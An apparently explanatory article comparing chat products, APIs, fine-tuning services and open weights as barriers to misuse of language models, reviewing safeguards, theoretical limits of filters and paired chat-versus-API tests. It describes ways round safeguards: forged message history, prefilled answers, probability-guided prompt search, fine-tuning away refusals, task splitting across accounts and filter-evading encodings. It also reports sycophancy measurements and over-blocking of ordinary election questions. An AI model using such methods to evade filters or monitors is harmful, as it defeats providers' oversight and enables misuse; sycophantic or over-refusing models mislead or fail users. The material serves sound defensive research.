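# Does offering only a chat product, rather than direct model access, reduce misuse?

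## What users control in a chat product, an API and a fine-tuning service

A large language model is a program that continues text, and the companies that build the most capable ones let the public use them in several ways. The most familiar is a chat product such as ChatGPT, in which the company has already chosen the instructions, tools and filters around the model. Software developers more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests to a model running on the company's computers. Some companies also run a fine-tuning service, in which a customer uploads examples and the company trains a copy of the model further on them but keeps the copy. The model's developer gives the most access by publishing its parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download, run and alter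 such an open-weight model.

A company worried about fraud, hacking or weapons could offer its new model only through a chat product. Users with harmful aims could not replace the company's instructions with their own, send a hundred thousand requests overnight or retrain the model to refuse less. The company would also have a record of what they asked and could close their accounts. But businesses could not build products on the model, and outside scientists would lose much of the access they need. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), which draws on interviews with AI researchers and a literature review, found that lack of access had ended some research agendas.

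### From staged release to structured access

OpenAI raised the question publicly in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a text-writing model, but published only a small version, citing the risk of malicious use. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. When it introduced GPT-3 in June 2020, it published no weights, and customers had to apply for access to an API. OpenAI argued that it could widen or narrow access to a hosted model as it learned how people used it, which a developer can't do once others have downloaded the weights.

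Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, named this approach "structured access" in 2022. His definition, which Bucknall and Trager quote, describes "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user", built by technical and often bureaucratic means. The controls must prevent the user from doing harm with the system and from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reproducing it. A fine-tuning service fits poorly with the requirement on modification because it sells users the ability to modify the system.

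In 2023 Irene Solaiman, of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, described model release as a gradient rather than a choice between open and closed. The gradient runs from fully closed systems through staged, hosted, API and downloadable access to fully open ones, so a hosted web page and an API are separate steps. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that the debate has focused too much on what developers release and too little on what people can actually use. It divides access into resources, technical usability and usefulness for the task. For example, anyone may download Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, but running it takes at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, plus the cost of servers, while a free chat page needs only a browser.

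A chat product gives each user less control, but it reaches far more users, including people who could never have set up a model themselves, so it no longer looks like the cautious option. Solaiman and colleagues list this wider reach as a risk of good interfaces. They note that people planning terrorist attacks have consulted popular interfaces, and that users got early versions of ChatGPT and Bard, Google's first chatbot, to write malicious code.

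### The model and the system around it

A model on its own only takes in text and produces a likely continuation. The provider builds a system around it to handle tasks such as recording who is asking and closing accounts, and most of the difference between a chat product and an API lies in that system.

A computer security student or an extortionist might ask a chat product how ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, spreads through an office network.

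The provider's server first assembles the text that the model will process. This text begins with the system prompt, which gives standing instructions about the model's role, tone and limits. In a chat product, the provider writes the system prompt. Any preferences the user has saved come next, followed by the earlier messages and the new question. The server has to include the earlier messages every time because a chat model does not remember a conversation (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Hidden in Plain Sight*). At each turn, the model processes one structured text that contains the whole exchange so far.

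An input filter may check this text before the model answers. The filter is a separate classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "asks for help with a weapon", and it can block a request that the main model would have answered. The ransomware question would probably pass, since textbooks discuss the subject.

Next the model writes its answer. Its developer has used examples and feedback to train it to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. This is the only safeguard stored in the model's parameters, so it comes with the model in the API as well as the chat product, but anyone who can change the parameters can weaken it. Users can also sometimes find a jailbreak, which is an input that gets the model to help where its training should have made it refuse.

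An output filter then checks what the model has written. Chat products usually show an answer word by word, so the user may read the dangerous part before the filter finishes. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page of its API documentation, describes a setup that runs the check first and shows no text if the check fails. Anthropic runs one classifier for cybersecurity and another for biology around Claude Opus 5.5. When they block an API request, the customer receives a refusal that names the policy area, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

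Finally, the provider stores the exchange in the account's record and can review a customer's requests together, which a filter on single messages cannot do. A question about ransomware is weak evidence of misuse on its own, but stronger evidence after a week of questions about one hospital's computers. This account-level monitoring can lead to a warning, a restriction or a ban. Separate access rules determine who may have an account and which models they can use. These rules include age and country limits, caps on the number of requests, and trusted access, which gives vetted users a more capable or less restricted model.

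API requests go through much of the same processing as chat messages. OpenAI describes account-level checks that cover ChatGPT, its programming tool Codex and the API. The first stage, assembling the model's input, differs most because the API customer writes much of the text that the provider would write in a chat product.

### The controls in each form of access

Bucknall and Trager sort access to a model into five categories: sampling from it (sending text and getting answers), fine-tuning it, inspecting its internal workings, modifying them, and having background information such as its training data. Within sampling, they separate an API from a chat window because a program can send requests to an API automatically and may be able to adjust how the model generates answers. The table divides access more finely and shows what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broadly offer in late 2026, with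 open weights for comparison.

| Control | Chat product | API | Fine-tuning service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Provider writes it; user can add preferences | Customer writes it | Customer writes it | User writes it |
| Earlier messages | Provider keeps them; user cannot write the model's turns | Customer supplies them, with some checks on edits | As in the API | Full control |
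| Start of the model's answer | No control | No longer available on several recent models | As in the API | Full control |
| Sampling settings | No control | No longer available on many recent models | As in the API | Full control |
| Token probabilities | Not shown | On GPT-6 models, only with reasoning off | As in the API | Full view |
| Request volume | Limits by plan, mostly manual use | Automated, with rate limits | Automated, with rate limits | Own hardware is the only limit |
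| Attached tools | Provider's selection, plus services the user connects | Provider's tools and the customer's own | As in the API | Any |
| Parameters | No access | No access | Indirect change through training, no view | Full view and full control |

An API customer writes the system prompt from scratch, which gives the model context for everything that follows. The customer can describe the user as a nurse, a novelist or a security tester without the provider knowing whether that is true.

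Wei and colleagues point out that API customers can also invent earlier messages, including things the model supposedly said, because they send the chat history with each request. Someone using a web page can submit only the next message. Only the interface enforces this limit. The model receives the history and the new message as one input, and nothing in that input guarantees that the model will tell real history from false.

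Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* state that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, rejects a request that changes an earlier message and then sends back the model's saved reasoning from a later turn. This ties the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. Users can still invent conversation history if they leave out the saved reasoning, because the check then has nothing to compare.

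Several APIs also used to let customers write the first words of the model's answer. Because a model continues the text before it, an answer that begins by agreeing is more likely to keep agreeing. Programmers mostly used the feature for routine purposes, such as forcing an answer into a particular format.

Sampling settings affect how a system picks each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a model writes. At each step, the model scores every possible next token, and the system converts the scores into probabilities and picks one. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the highest-scoring token, while higher temperatures make less likely tokens more likely to be picked. Two related settings, top-p and top-k, limit how many tokens it can pick from. Someone who repeats a request at a high temperature will see a wider range of answers, including ones the model rarely gives. Changing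 the settings can also interfere directly with a safeguard. Anthropic watermarks text from some of its models, and warns that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may lack the watermark when the customer has changed the temperature.

Token probabilities are the likelihoods a model assigns to possible next tokens before one is drawn. Customers can use them to see how close the model came to writing something else, which helps measure its confidence. They also help someone searching for wording that turns a refusal into an answer, because they can show whether a failed attempt came closer to working, while plain text often shows only that it failed.

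Providers have been withdrawing these finer controls. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, instructs developers to remove temperature, top-p and token probabilities from any request in which the model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra cannot run without reasoning, though some smaller models in the family can. Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k in its Gemini API on 21 July 2026. Gemini 3.6 Flash, released that day, ignores them and returns an error if a request ends with text attributed to the model, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Anthropic had already removed the sampling settings from Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter, which resells access to many developers' models. On Claude Haiku 5.5, from October 2026, using these settings can cause an error, as can writing the start of the model's answer.

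OpenAI's guide and Google Cloud's notes give no reason for the change, so we can't assume it was a safety measure. It still affects how to interpret older research, because experiments from 2023 or 2024 that relied on token probabilities or a prepared opening tested an API that gave users more control than they now get with many of the newest models. On those models, the API's remaining advantages over the chat product are the system prompt, the message history, automation and tools.

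Tools may be the largest of these. A tool is a program the model can call, for instance to search the web or run code. Through the API, GPT-6 can operate a computer's screen and coordinate several copies of itself, and the customer can connect it to any software they write. Google made its computer-use tool generally available in the Gemini API on 30 October 2026.

Chat products can now use tools as well as produce text, so their users can do things that once required an API and some programming. ChatGPT could run code in 2023. In July 2025 OpenAI added an agent, which carries out a task over many steps using a browser and a command line on a virtual computer. The provider still chooses the tools and often runs the machines they work on. Anthropic also now includes monthly API credits in its Max, Ultra and Team plans, so some chat subscribers have API access too.

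A fine-tuning service also gives customers indirect control over the model's parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies example requests with the answers they want, as Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes. Google also offers reinforcement learning, still as a preview in its web console, where the customer writes a rule that scores the model's attempts and training adjusts the model to score higher. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* explains that the finished model goes to an address in the customer's project. The customer can then send it requests through Google's servers. OpenAI will no longer let existing customers start new self-serve training jobs from 6 January 2027. Solaiman and colleagues note that fine-tuning can override a model's safeguards even when the customer means no harm.

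With open weights, the developer has nothing left to withhold. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, from a 2024 workshop with the software platform GitHub, names as the two main worries that people can train the safeguards away and that they can run the model on their own machines, where nobody monitors its use. The cost of hardware keeps some people from using the largest models, but it does little to prevent misuse of small ones. Solaiman and colleagues mention a reduced version of DeepSeek-R1 that runs on a personal computer.

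### Withholding controls and watching users

A chat product might reduce misuse because users lack certain controls, or because the provider can see what they do and stop them. Either mechanism can fail while the other still works.

Withholding a control can limit misuse even if nobody reviews the logs, but how much it helps depends on whether the misuser needs that control. The lack of an API is a serious obstacle for someone who plans to run the model ten thousand times against a list of targets. But someone who can get past refusal training with an ordinary typed message isn't hindered by the lack of a temperature setting.

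A provider can see and stop users only if it hosts the model, which it does with an API as well as a chat product. Solaiman and colleagues point out that providers can monitor a remote API, limit its rate of use, check who its customers are and cut them off. Partnership on AI likewise says that closed models in general, including API-only models, give providers more direct ways to respond to misuse. The ability to see and stop users therefore differs most between hosted models and open weights. The difference between a chat product and an API is smaller and concerns which users the provider can see.

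A chat account usually belongs to the person typing. An API account may belong to a reseller or to a company with a million users, and the provider sees only that customer's requests. OpenAI therefore asks customers to attach a code for each end user, so that it can trace abuse to one individual. Without these codes, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation in cases involving cybersecurity. Anthropic introduced a similar system in October 2026. Both systems rely on the customer's cooperation, and a customer who is misusing the model has no reason to cooperate. Banning a chat user also has limits, because the user can try to open another account, at little cost if accounts are free.

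OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell API access to models that their chat products use. Someone who finds the chat product too restrictive can pay for the API, so the chat product's missing controls hinder only people who do not know about the API, cannot pay or do not want to give payment details. To restrict anyone else, the provider would have to keep that model out of its API or open the API only to vetted customers.

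### Three kinds of misuse

How much any of this matters depends on what the misuser is trying to do.

Some harm could follow from a single dangerous answer, such as the missing step in making a toxin. Preventing it depends almost entirely on refusal training and the filters, because the misuser needs them to fail only once. Limits on volume do little except reduce the number of attempts, and attached tools hardly matter. Account-level monitoring may catch someone who has to try many wordings, but someone banned after a successful attempt still has the answer.

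Breaking into a company's network can take days of sustained help with finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it, working out why the code failed and trying again. Tools make this much easier, and an API customer can connect the model to their own scanning software and leave it running. A chat product with an agent now offers some of the same persistence, within limits the provider sets. Long jobs also give account-level monitoring far more evidence than a single question does. The series of requests shows somebody working through a stranger's network, even though any one of them may look like routine maintenance. The provider also has time to act before the work is finished.

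Some misuse does harm through volume. A polite email asking a customer to confirm an address is harmless, and a model will rightly write it, but fifty thousand of them, each adjusted to its recipient, are a fraud campaign. Filters that judge one request at a time are unlikely to detect the campaign, and refusal training helps little when each request looks harmless. Bulk misuse depends on automation, so a chat product's limits should be most effective here, though Solaiman and colleagues observe that price can also deter large-scale generation and that the effect of disinformation is limited by its distribution. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, also requires volume. A rival who wants to copy a model's abilities this way needs a very large number of answers, and may not care whether any particular one is dangerous.

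## Theoretical arguments about what a restricted interface can prevent

Shevlane argued in *Structured Access* (2022) that structured access works best through cloud services. This argument supports hosting a model instead of publishing its weights, but it doesn't show whether a hosted chat product prevents any misuse that a hosted API does not.

### Nested access

An API customer can send the same model anything a person can type into a chat product, and will get the same range of answers if they copy the provider's system prompt and settings. The customer can also do things a chat user cannot, such as writing a different system prompt. An attacker's best option through the API is therefore at least as good as their best option in chat. Access to fine-tuning or to the weights is likewise at least as useful to an attacker as the API, because a fine-tuning customer can choose not to train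 the model, and someone who has downloaded the weights can run them unaltered.

If the safeguards are equal, the best available attack can only stay the same or get stronger as access widens. This argument does not show how much stronger, and the increase is zero if an ordinary typed message already gets the harmful answer. It also concerns only the best attack, which most people with harmful aims will never find. Someone who cannot program, for example, may have less success with an API than with a chat page.

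In practice, the safeguards on chat and API products are often unequal. A provider can filter either product more strictly than the other. A chat product may include web search and a virtual computer, which an API customer would have to set up. A chat account may require only an email address, while the API requires a payment card. Because of such differences, an attack that works in chat can fail through the API.

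A provider can also base its restrictions on the user or the subject instead of the product. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a system in which many people can use a capable model, but the system checks for permission when someone requests a dual-use capability (one with both legitimate and harmful uses). Under such a system, a vetted biologist using the chat page could have access to more capabilities than an unvetted API customer.

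### Attempts, bans and new accounts

The nested-access argument ranks the forms of access but does not measure how much they differ. A simple probability model shows what the size of the difference depends on. The model's numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose each attempt to get a harmful answer succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

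1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.001 and no one is banned, a person who types 50 messages, perhaps in an afternoon, has a 4.9% chance of at least one success. A program could send 5,000 overnight, which raises the chance to 99.3%.

Now suppose that the provider bans the account after a failed attempt with probability b. Each attempt can succeed, with probability p, or fail and bring a ban, with probability (1 − p)b. Otherwise it fails without a ban and the attacker tries again from the same position. Those harmless failures only delay the outcome, so the chance that an account succeeds before its ban is:

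s = p / (p + (1 − p)b)

If each attempt carries a 2% chance of a ban (b = 0.02), an account lasts about 48 attempts on average, and the chance of success with one account, s, is about 4.8%. This ban rate removes nearly all the benefit of automation for someone with a single account. Someone with K accounts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)^K, which is about 91% for 50 accounts.

A success takes 1/p, or 1,000, attempts on average with or without bans, but bans mean losing about 20 accounts along the way. Those accounts are easy to replace if a new one takes a minute to open, and hard to replace if each requires a new identity document. A provider could also raise b to 0.2, or train the model so that p falls to 0.0001. Either change would cut the chance of success with 50 accounts to about 22%.

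All these figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. Suppose nine out of ten harmful requests never get an answer, however often someone asks, and the tenth gets one with probability 0.01 on each attempt. The average success rate is still 0.001, but someone who makes 5,000 attempts at a randomly chosen request now has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. Dependence can also help attackers, who learn from failed attempts which approaches to drop. Bans may not be independent either, because a provider that notices one payment card behind 50 accounts can close them all at once.

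The form of access can change every quantity in the model. A chat product most clearly reduces N, and its fixed system prompt and message history may also reduce p. A fine-tuning service can raise p for every later request if the training weakens the model's refusals, and screening the training data is an imperfect safeguard. The form of access has a less certain effect on b and on the price of an account. API bans are harder to target when resellers mix traffic from different customers, but a paid API account can be harder to replace than a free chat account.

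### Behaviour that training makes rare

No provider can be sure that p is zero. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain conditions, some prompt will bring back any behaviour that training makes rare but does not remove.

They treat the model's output as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

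P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the badly behaved source, P₋, before any prompt. Safety training makes α very small. The prompt then shifts the weights by Bayes' rule, so sentences that the bad source is much more likely to produce increase its weight. Suppose each such sentence multiplies the odds of the bad source by roughly e^β, where β measures how easy the sources are to tell apart. After n sentences, the odds have risen from near α to about α·e^(βn). The bad source outweighs the rest of the mixture once n passes about ln(1/α)/β.

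The full theorem adds a safety margin. It guarantees that a prompt of this many sentences will bring the model's average behaviour to within ε of the bad source's level, on a scale from −1 to +1:

(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

Because α appears inside a logarithm, making the behaviour much rarer lengthens the prompt only a little. With α at one in a hundred million, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of 4.4 sentences. Making the behaviour another hundred million times rarer adds fewer than four sentences.

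Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They could not extract a real "bad source" from it, so they used a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable. The original model switched to the undesired behaviour after about three sentences. The experiments covered disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are matters of tone and opinion. They are weak evidence about technical help with a weapon, because that help also has to be correct, and no prompt can draw out a fact that a model never learned and can't work out.

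The proof requires that α be above zero, that the bad source stay bad whatever the prompt, and that it remain distinguishable from the good source as the text gets longer. The theorem would not apply if training truly deleted the behaviour, but Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that current methods mostly lower the probability of harmful outputs.

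Under one extension of the theorem, when a provider places its own instructions before the conversation, the prompt length that guarantees misbehaviour grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. In the experiment, such instructions delayed the change to misbehaviour by about one sentence. Under a second extension, the model's own well-behaved replies in a conversation also count as evidence for the good source, so the user needs more text in total. A chat user has to overcome both obstacles, while an API customer can omit the provider's instructions and write a message history without those replies.

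Wolf and colleagues note that limits on prompt length "may serve as guardrails in theory". But if a few sentences are enough to elicit harmful output, the limit would have to be shorter than an ordinary email to prevent it.

### Judging text by its meaning

Wolf and colleagues studied the model without filters. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a filter could reliably block text based on its meaning rather than on particular words.

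Glukhov and colleagues first consider a provider that wants to block any code that would behave maliciously when run. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, shows that for any non-trivial property of what a program computes, no algorithm can correctly decide whether every possible program has it. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because it concerns machines with unlimited memory, while real models and computers are finite. But they add that detecting malicious software has also proved hard in practice.

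The paper's other proof does cover outputs of limited length. It assumes that a model can follow instructions to disguise its answer in a form that only the user knows how to reverse, that the filter sees only the answer, and that the filter must treat a disguised harmful text as harmful whenever the recipient can recover the original. Any harmless-looking text could then be a disguised harmful one, so a filter that followed this rule consistently would have to block everything or allow everything.

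The conclusion depends on those strict assumptions. Models in 2023 often made mistakes when rewriting text by rule, but Glukhov and colleagues expected tools such as code interpreters to prevent these mistakes. Chat products now include such tools, so withholding the API does not restore the protection that the mistakes provided. The proof does not cover a filter that sees the user's request as well as the answer, because the instructions for the disguise may be visible in the request.

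A filter that judges one request at a time cannot detect task splitting, however well it understands the text. The user breaks a harmful task into parts that are harmless by themselves, asks for each in a separate conversation and puts the answers together. Glukhov and colleagues call this "mosaic prompts". *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who apply for jobs under false identities. They want a cover letter and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do.

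To split a task, an attacker must know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Someone with that knowledge may need little help. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model could be made to spell out any forbidden text letter by letter, but a user who already knew the letters would learn nothing. Brown and colleagues describe how an attacker could reduce this burden by using a weaker model without safeguards to divide the task and combine a stronger model's answers. They measure the stronger model's contribution as the attacker's success rate with both models minus the success rate with the weaker model alone.

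A provider could refuse more of the harmless parts, but this would also affect everyone who wants them for ordinary reasons. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), a follow-up to *LLM Censorship*, concludes that adequate defences will inevitably make a model less useful to honest users. A user can request the parts without an API by opening several chat conversations, although automation makes a task with hundreds of parts much less tedious.

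### Filters weaker than the model

A provider pays to run its filters on every request, so it wants them to be cheaper and faster than the model they protect. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that such filters can miss harmful requests.

Ball and colleagues' proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic device from the 1990s. The maker of a puzzle can hide a message in it quickly, but anyone else needs a long computation to extract it, and using more computers in parallel does not shorten the wait. Ball and colleagues construct a model that solves such puzzles and follows the instructions inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model does not have time to find those instructions, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

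The result assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide something among them, and that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings. Most importantly, the theorem shows that some models cannot be protected in this way, but not that ChatGPT or Claude is one of them. Ball and colleagues admit that their model's behaviour may be contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

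Ball and colleagues also prove that an output filter can miss harmful answers, even with more computing time than the model, if recognising the harm is computationally hard. Their proof uses a standard of harm specially constructed to be hard to recognise. They agree that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise, as it might be in a well-known recipe for a poison.

The theorem applies equally to a chat product and an API if both use the same fast filter. To close the gap, a provider would have to use more computation for filtering or use signals from inside the model, and it can do either without changing the interface.

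### What an attack costs

These proofs establish that a way through exists, but not that it is easy to find. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists only when some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the rules. Otherwise every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, though these can still be a tiny share of what people actually send. For any pattern of use and any tolerated error rate above zero, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate, but the proof gives no general method for building it.

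A low average error rate is little reassurance when an attacker chooses the inputs, as Amer and colleagues also point out. The expected loss depends on how many users are attackers, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does.

Amer and colleagues also note that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified list of actions if it sees every action and can stop each one in time. A provider may be able to meet these conditions when the model's tools run on the provider's own machines, as they often do in a chat product, but not when an API customer's software carries out the actions. The guarantee does not cover text that is harmful because of what it means.

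The three limit results also mostly leave out account-level monitoring. Glukhov and colleagues set aside methods that combine several sources of information, and recommend access controls and user monitoring as ordinary security measures. Later experiments support monitoring users for task splitting. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compared monitors that saw the whole history with monitors that saw one message. Seeing the history improved the scores of all nine models tested both ways, by 0.033 to 0.089 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the test reused harmful tasks on which earlier researchers had already found the effect. Brown and colleagues also found that reviewing a user's past requests worked better than judging each one alone, but attackers could still often avoid detection.

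Monitoring by account fails when an attacker splits a task across accounts that the provider cannot link. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the provider's records can be identical whether one attacker is collecting all the answers or several strangers each want one. A better classifier does not help, because the records do not show who receives the answers.

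Retries raise the attacker's chance of getting every part. In the simplest case, that chance can be calculated by applying the earlier formula for repeated attempts to each part and multiplying the results. If a task has four parts and the provider allows each request half the time, an attacker who tries each part once gets all four about 6% of the time, and one who tries each part up to five times gets all four about 88% of the time. Sun and colleagues conclude that a defence needs reliable links between accounts, a real cost for new identities and retries, or some control over how people use the answers.

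*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring safeguards by how much they delay an attacker. Paid testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each answer takes. When the system would have banned a tester, the tester keeps the account, and the developer adds the time that a separate team needed to get around the identity checks and open a new one. If a project requires r requests at a rate of Q per day, and evading the safeguards takes E(r) days in total, the project lasts r/Q + E(r) days instead of r/Q. Sixty requests at three a day would take 20 days without safeguards. If each answer required an extra day of evasion, the same project would take 80 days, and many people would give up.

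The developer combines this delay with experts' estimates of how long people are willing to persist. Clymer and colleagues call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes that each person's project is independent, which stops being true when someone publishes a jailbreak that works for everybody. They simulated that event with example numbers and found that risk took three months to cross the chosen threshold, long enough for a developer to repair the safeguards or restrict access. They acknowledge that the argument is hard to make where a few requests can cause serious harm, because the attacker may finish before the developer responds.

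## Paired tests of the same model through its chat interface and its API

In theory, if the safeguards are equal, an attacker can do at least as well through an API as through a chat product. Outside researchers can look for differences by sending identical text to both versions of a model and comparing the answers. Most of these paired tests have measured ordinary performance or how a model treats a troubled user. A few are more relevant to misuse because they recorded which version declined or softened its answer.

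### Accuracy on standard benchmarks

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families, through both the web page and the closest matching API model. The questions came from nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. Their software opened a fresh browser for each question, with memory off and, where the product allowed it, tools off. It submitted the question to every browser and API session within seconds of each other, so that a model update was unlikely to affect only one side. The software asked each question five times on each side, and the same grading program scored all the answers.

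| Benchmark | What it tests | API score (%) | Chat score (%) | Widest API lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 99.0 | 98.6 | GPT 5.3 Instant, 1.2 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 98.7 | 97.0 | GPT 5.3 Instant, 5.0 |
| HellaSwag | Likeliest continuation of a scene | 94.4 | 93.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3.3 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 94.7 | 93.2 | GPT 5.4 Thinking, 4.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 92.0 | 89.1 | GPT 5.3 Instant, 8.7 |
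| WinoGrande | What an ambiguous word refers to | 93.8 | 88.5 | GPT 5.4 Thinking, 19.0 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 93.3 | 91.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.6 |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge | 49.9 | 46.0 | Gemini 3 Flash Fast, 9.8 |
| AITA | Siding with whoever is asking | 79.1 | 67.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5, 28.4 |

On average, the API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher. More than a third of that gap comes from AITA, which measures sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. Each item describes a quarrel twice, once from each side, and a model loses the point if it finds the writer blameless both times. Across the other eight benchmarks, the average gap is about 2.3 points.

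All seven systems scored lower overall in chat than through the API, by 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) to 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). But GPT 5.3 Instant did better in chat on two benchmarks, HellaSwag and BBQ, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same in chat and through the API on ARC and TruthfulQA. Chat answers also varied more from one run to the next. Two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time in chat and 96.9% of the time through the API.

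Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the chat product. Adding publicly circulated copies of the providers' system prompts lowered the API's repeat agreement almost to the chat level, but the average accuracy gap, ignoring direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points across the five systems they could test this way. Changing the temperature or top-p had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one of eight tests. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so the real prompts could still explain part of the gap.

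### Why a small accuracy gap is no safety barrier

These scores measure how well a model does harmless tasks, and a model that misreads a few more ambiguous sentences can still write a convincing fraudulent email. The gap might matter more in a long task, where small differences in reliability add up.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and GPT 5.4 Thinking gets each step right as often as it answered correctly in the benchmarks, which was 88.9% of the time through the API and about 84.3% in chat. If a single unnoticed mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing it is 9.5% through the API and 3.3% in chat. But someone who can check each step, for instance by running the code, can ask again when it fails. With up to three independent tries per step, the chances rise to 97% and 93%. Real retries help less because models tend to repeat their mistakes, but a user can also reword the question or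 correct the answer by hand. The gap would therefore mainly hinder people who cannot tell whether an answer is correct.

Even then, the next model could cancel out the handicap that a provider was relying on to limit misuse. GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 differed by an average of 4.5 points per benchmark through the API, about as much as GPT 5.4's scores fell in the chat interface. A real barrier would have to stop the model from giving harmful help, and none of the nine benchmarks includes requests for such help.

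### Refusals in one version but not the other

In 2024, Microsoft and Google made their chatbots, Copilot and Gemini, decline questions about elections. They were responding to AI Forensics, a European group that audits online platforms, and the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur, which had together shown that chatbots would recommend disinformation as a campaign strategy. *(S)elected Moderation*, by Romano, Stanusch and colleagues, found in tests for AI Forensics that Gemini's web version declined 98% of election prompts, while the API version had no such safeguard. A propagandist could avoid the block by switching to the API, where the model's own training was the main remaining obstacle.

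Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, explain this kind of difference by distinguishing "active" from "passive" moderation. Active moderation is a layer on top of the model that blocks an answer and usually replaces it with a stock refusal. It protects only the products in which the provider installs it. Passive moderation, which includes refusal training, changes the model itself.

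A company can add a blocking layer to its chat product within weeks of a scandal and loosen it just as quickly. Stanusch and colleagues gave Copilot 1,000 election prompts in ten languages, running each prompt twice. Copilot blocked 93% of the English prompts about the European Parliament election but only 23% of the Greek ones. When they repeated part of the test by hand three months later, the English blocking rate had dropped from 90% to 30%, and Microsoft had given little explanation. The prompts were questions that ordinary citizens might ask, so a high blocking rate also meant that many honest voters got no answer.

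The paired test whose prompts most resemble harmful requests is a small one from October 2025. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the chat interface and the API. Some were plain historical questions, such as what happened in Tiananmen Square. Others expressed hatred of a religious group or asked how to kill a political leader. Two human raters and two AI judges, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, decided which answer in each pair was more "moderated", meaning more filtered, hedged or evasive.

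| Judge | Gemini: API more moderated | Gemini: chat more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated | ChatGPT: chat more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 18 | 13 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 42 | 5 | 78 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that chat products are consistently more restrictive, and every row of the table leans that way. But the human raters, two co-authors working together, saw no difference in 90 of the Gemini pairs and 96 of the ChatGPT pairs. The few remaining pairs could easily have split this way by chance. The AI judges disagreed widely with the humans and with each other. A separate classifier, which labelled each answer individually, even found more moderation in Gemini's API (89% of answers) than in its chat product (78%).

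A "more moderated" answer may also contain the same information with a warning attached, which would make no difference to someone seeking dangerous help. ChatGPT's web answers were about twice as long as its API answers, and some of the extra text could be warnings. The study didn't measure how much usable help each answer gave.

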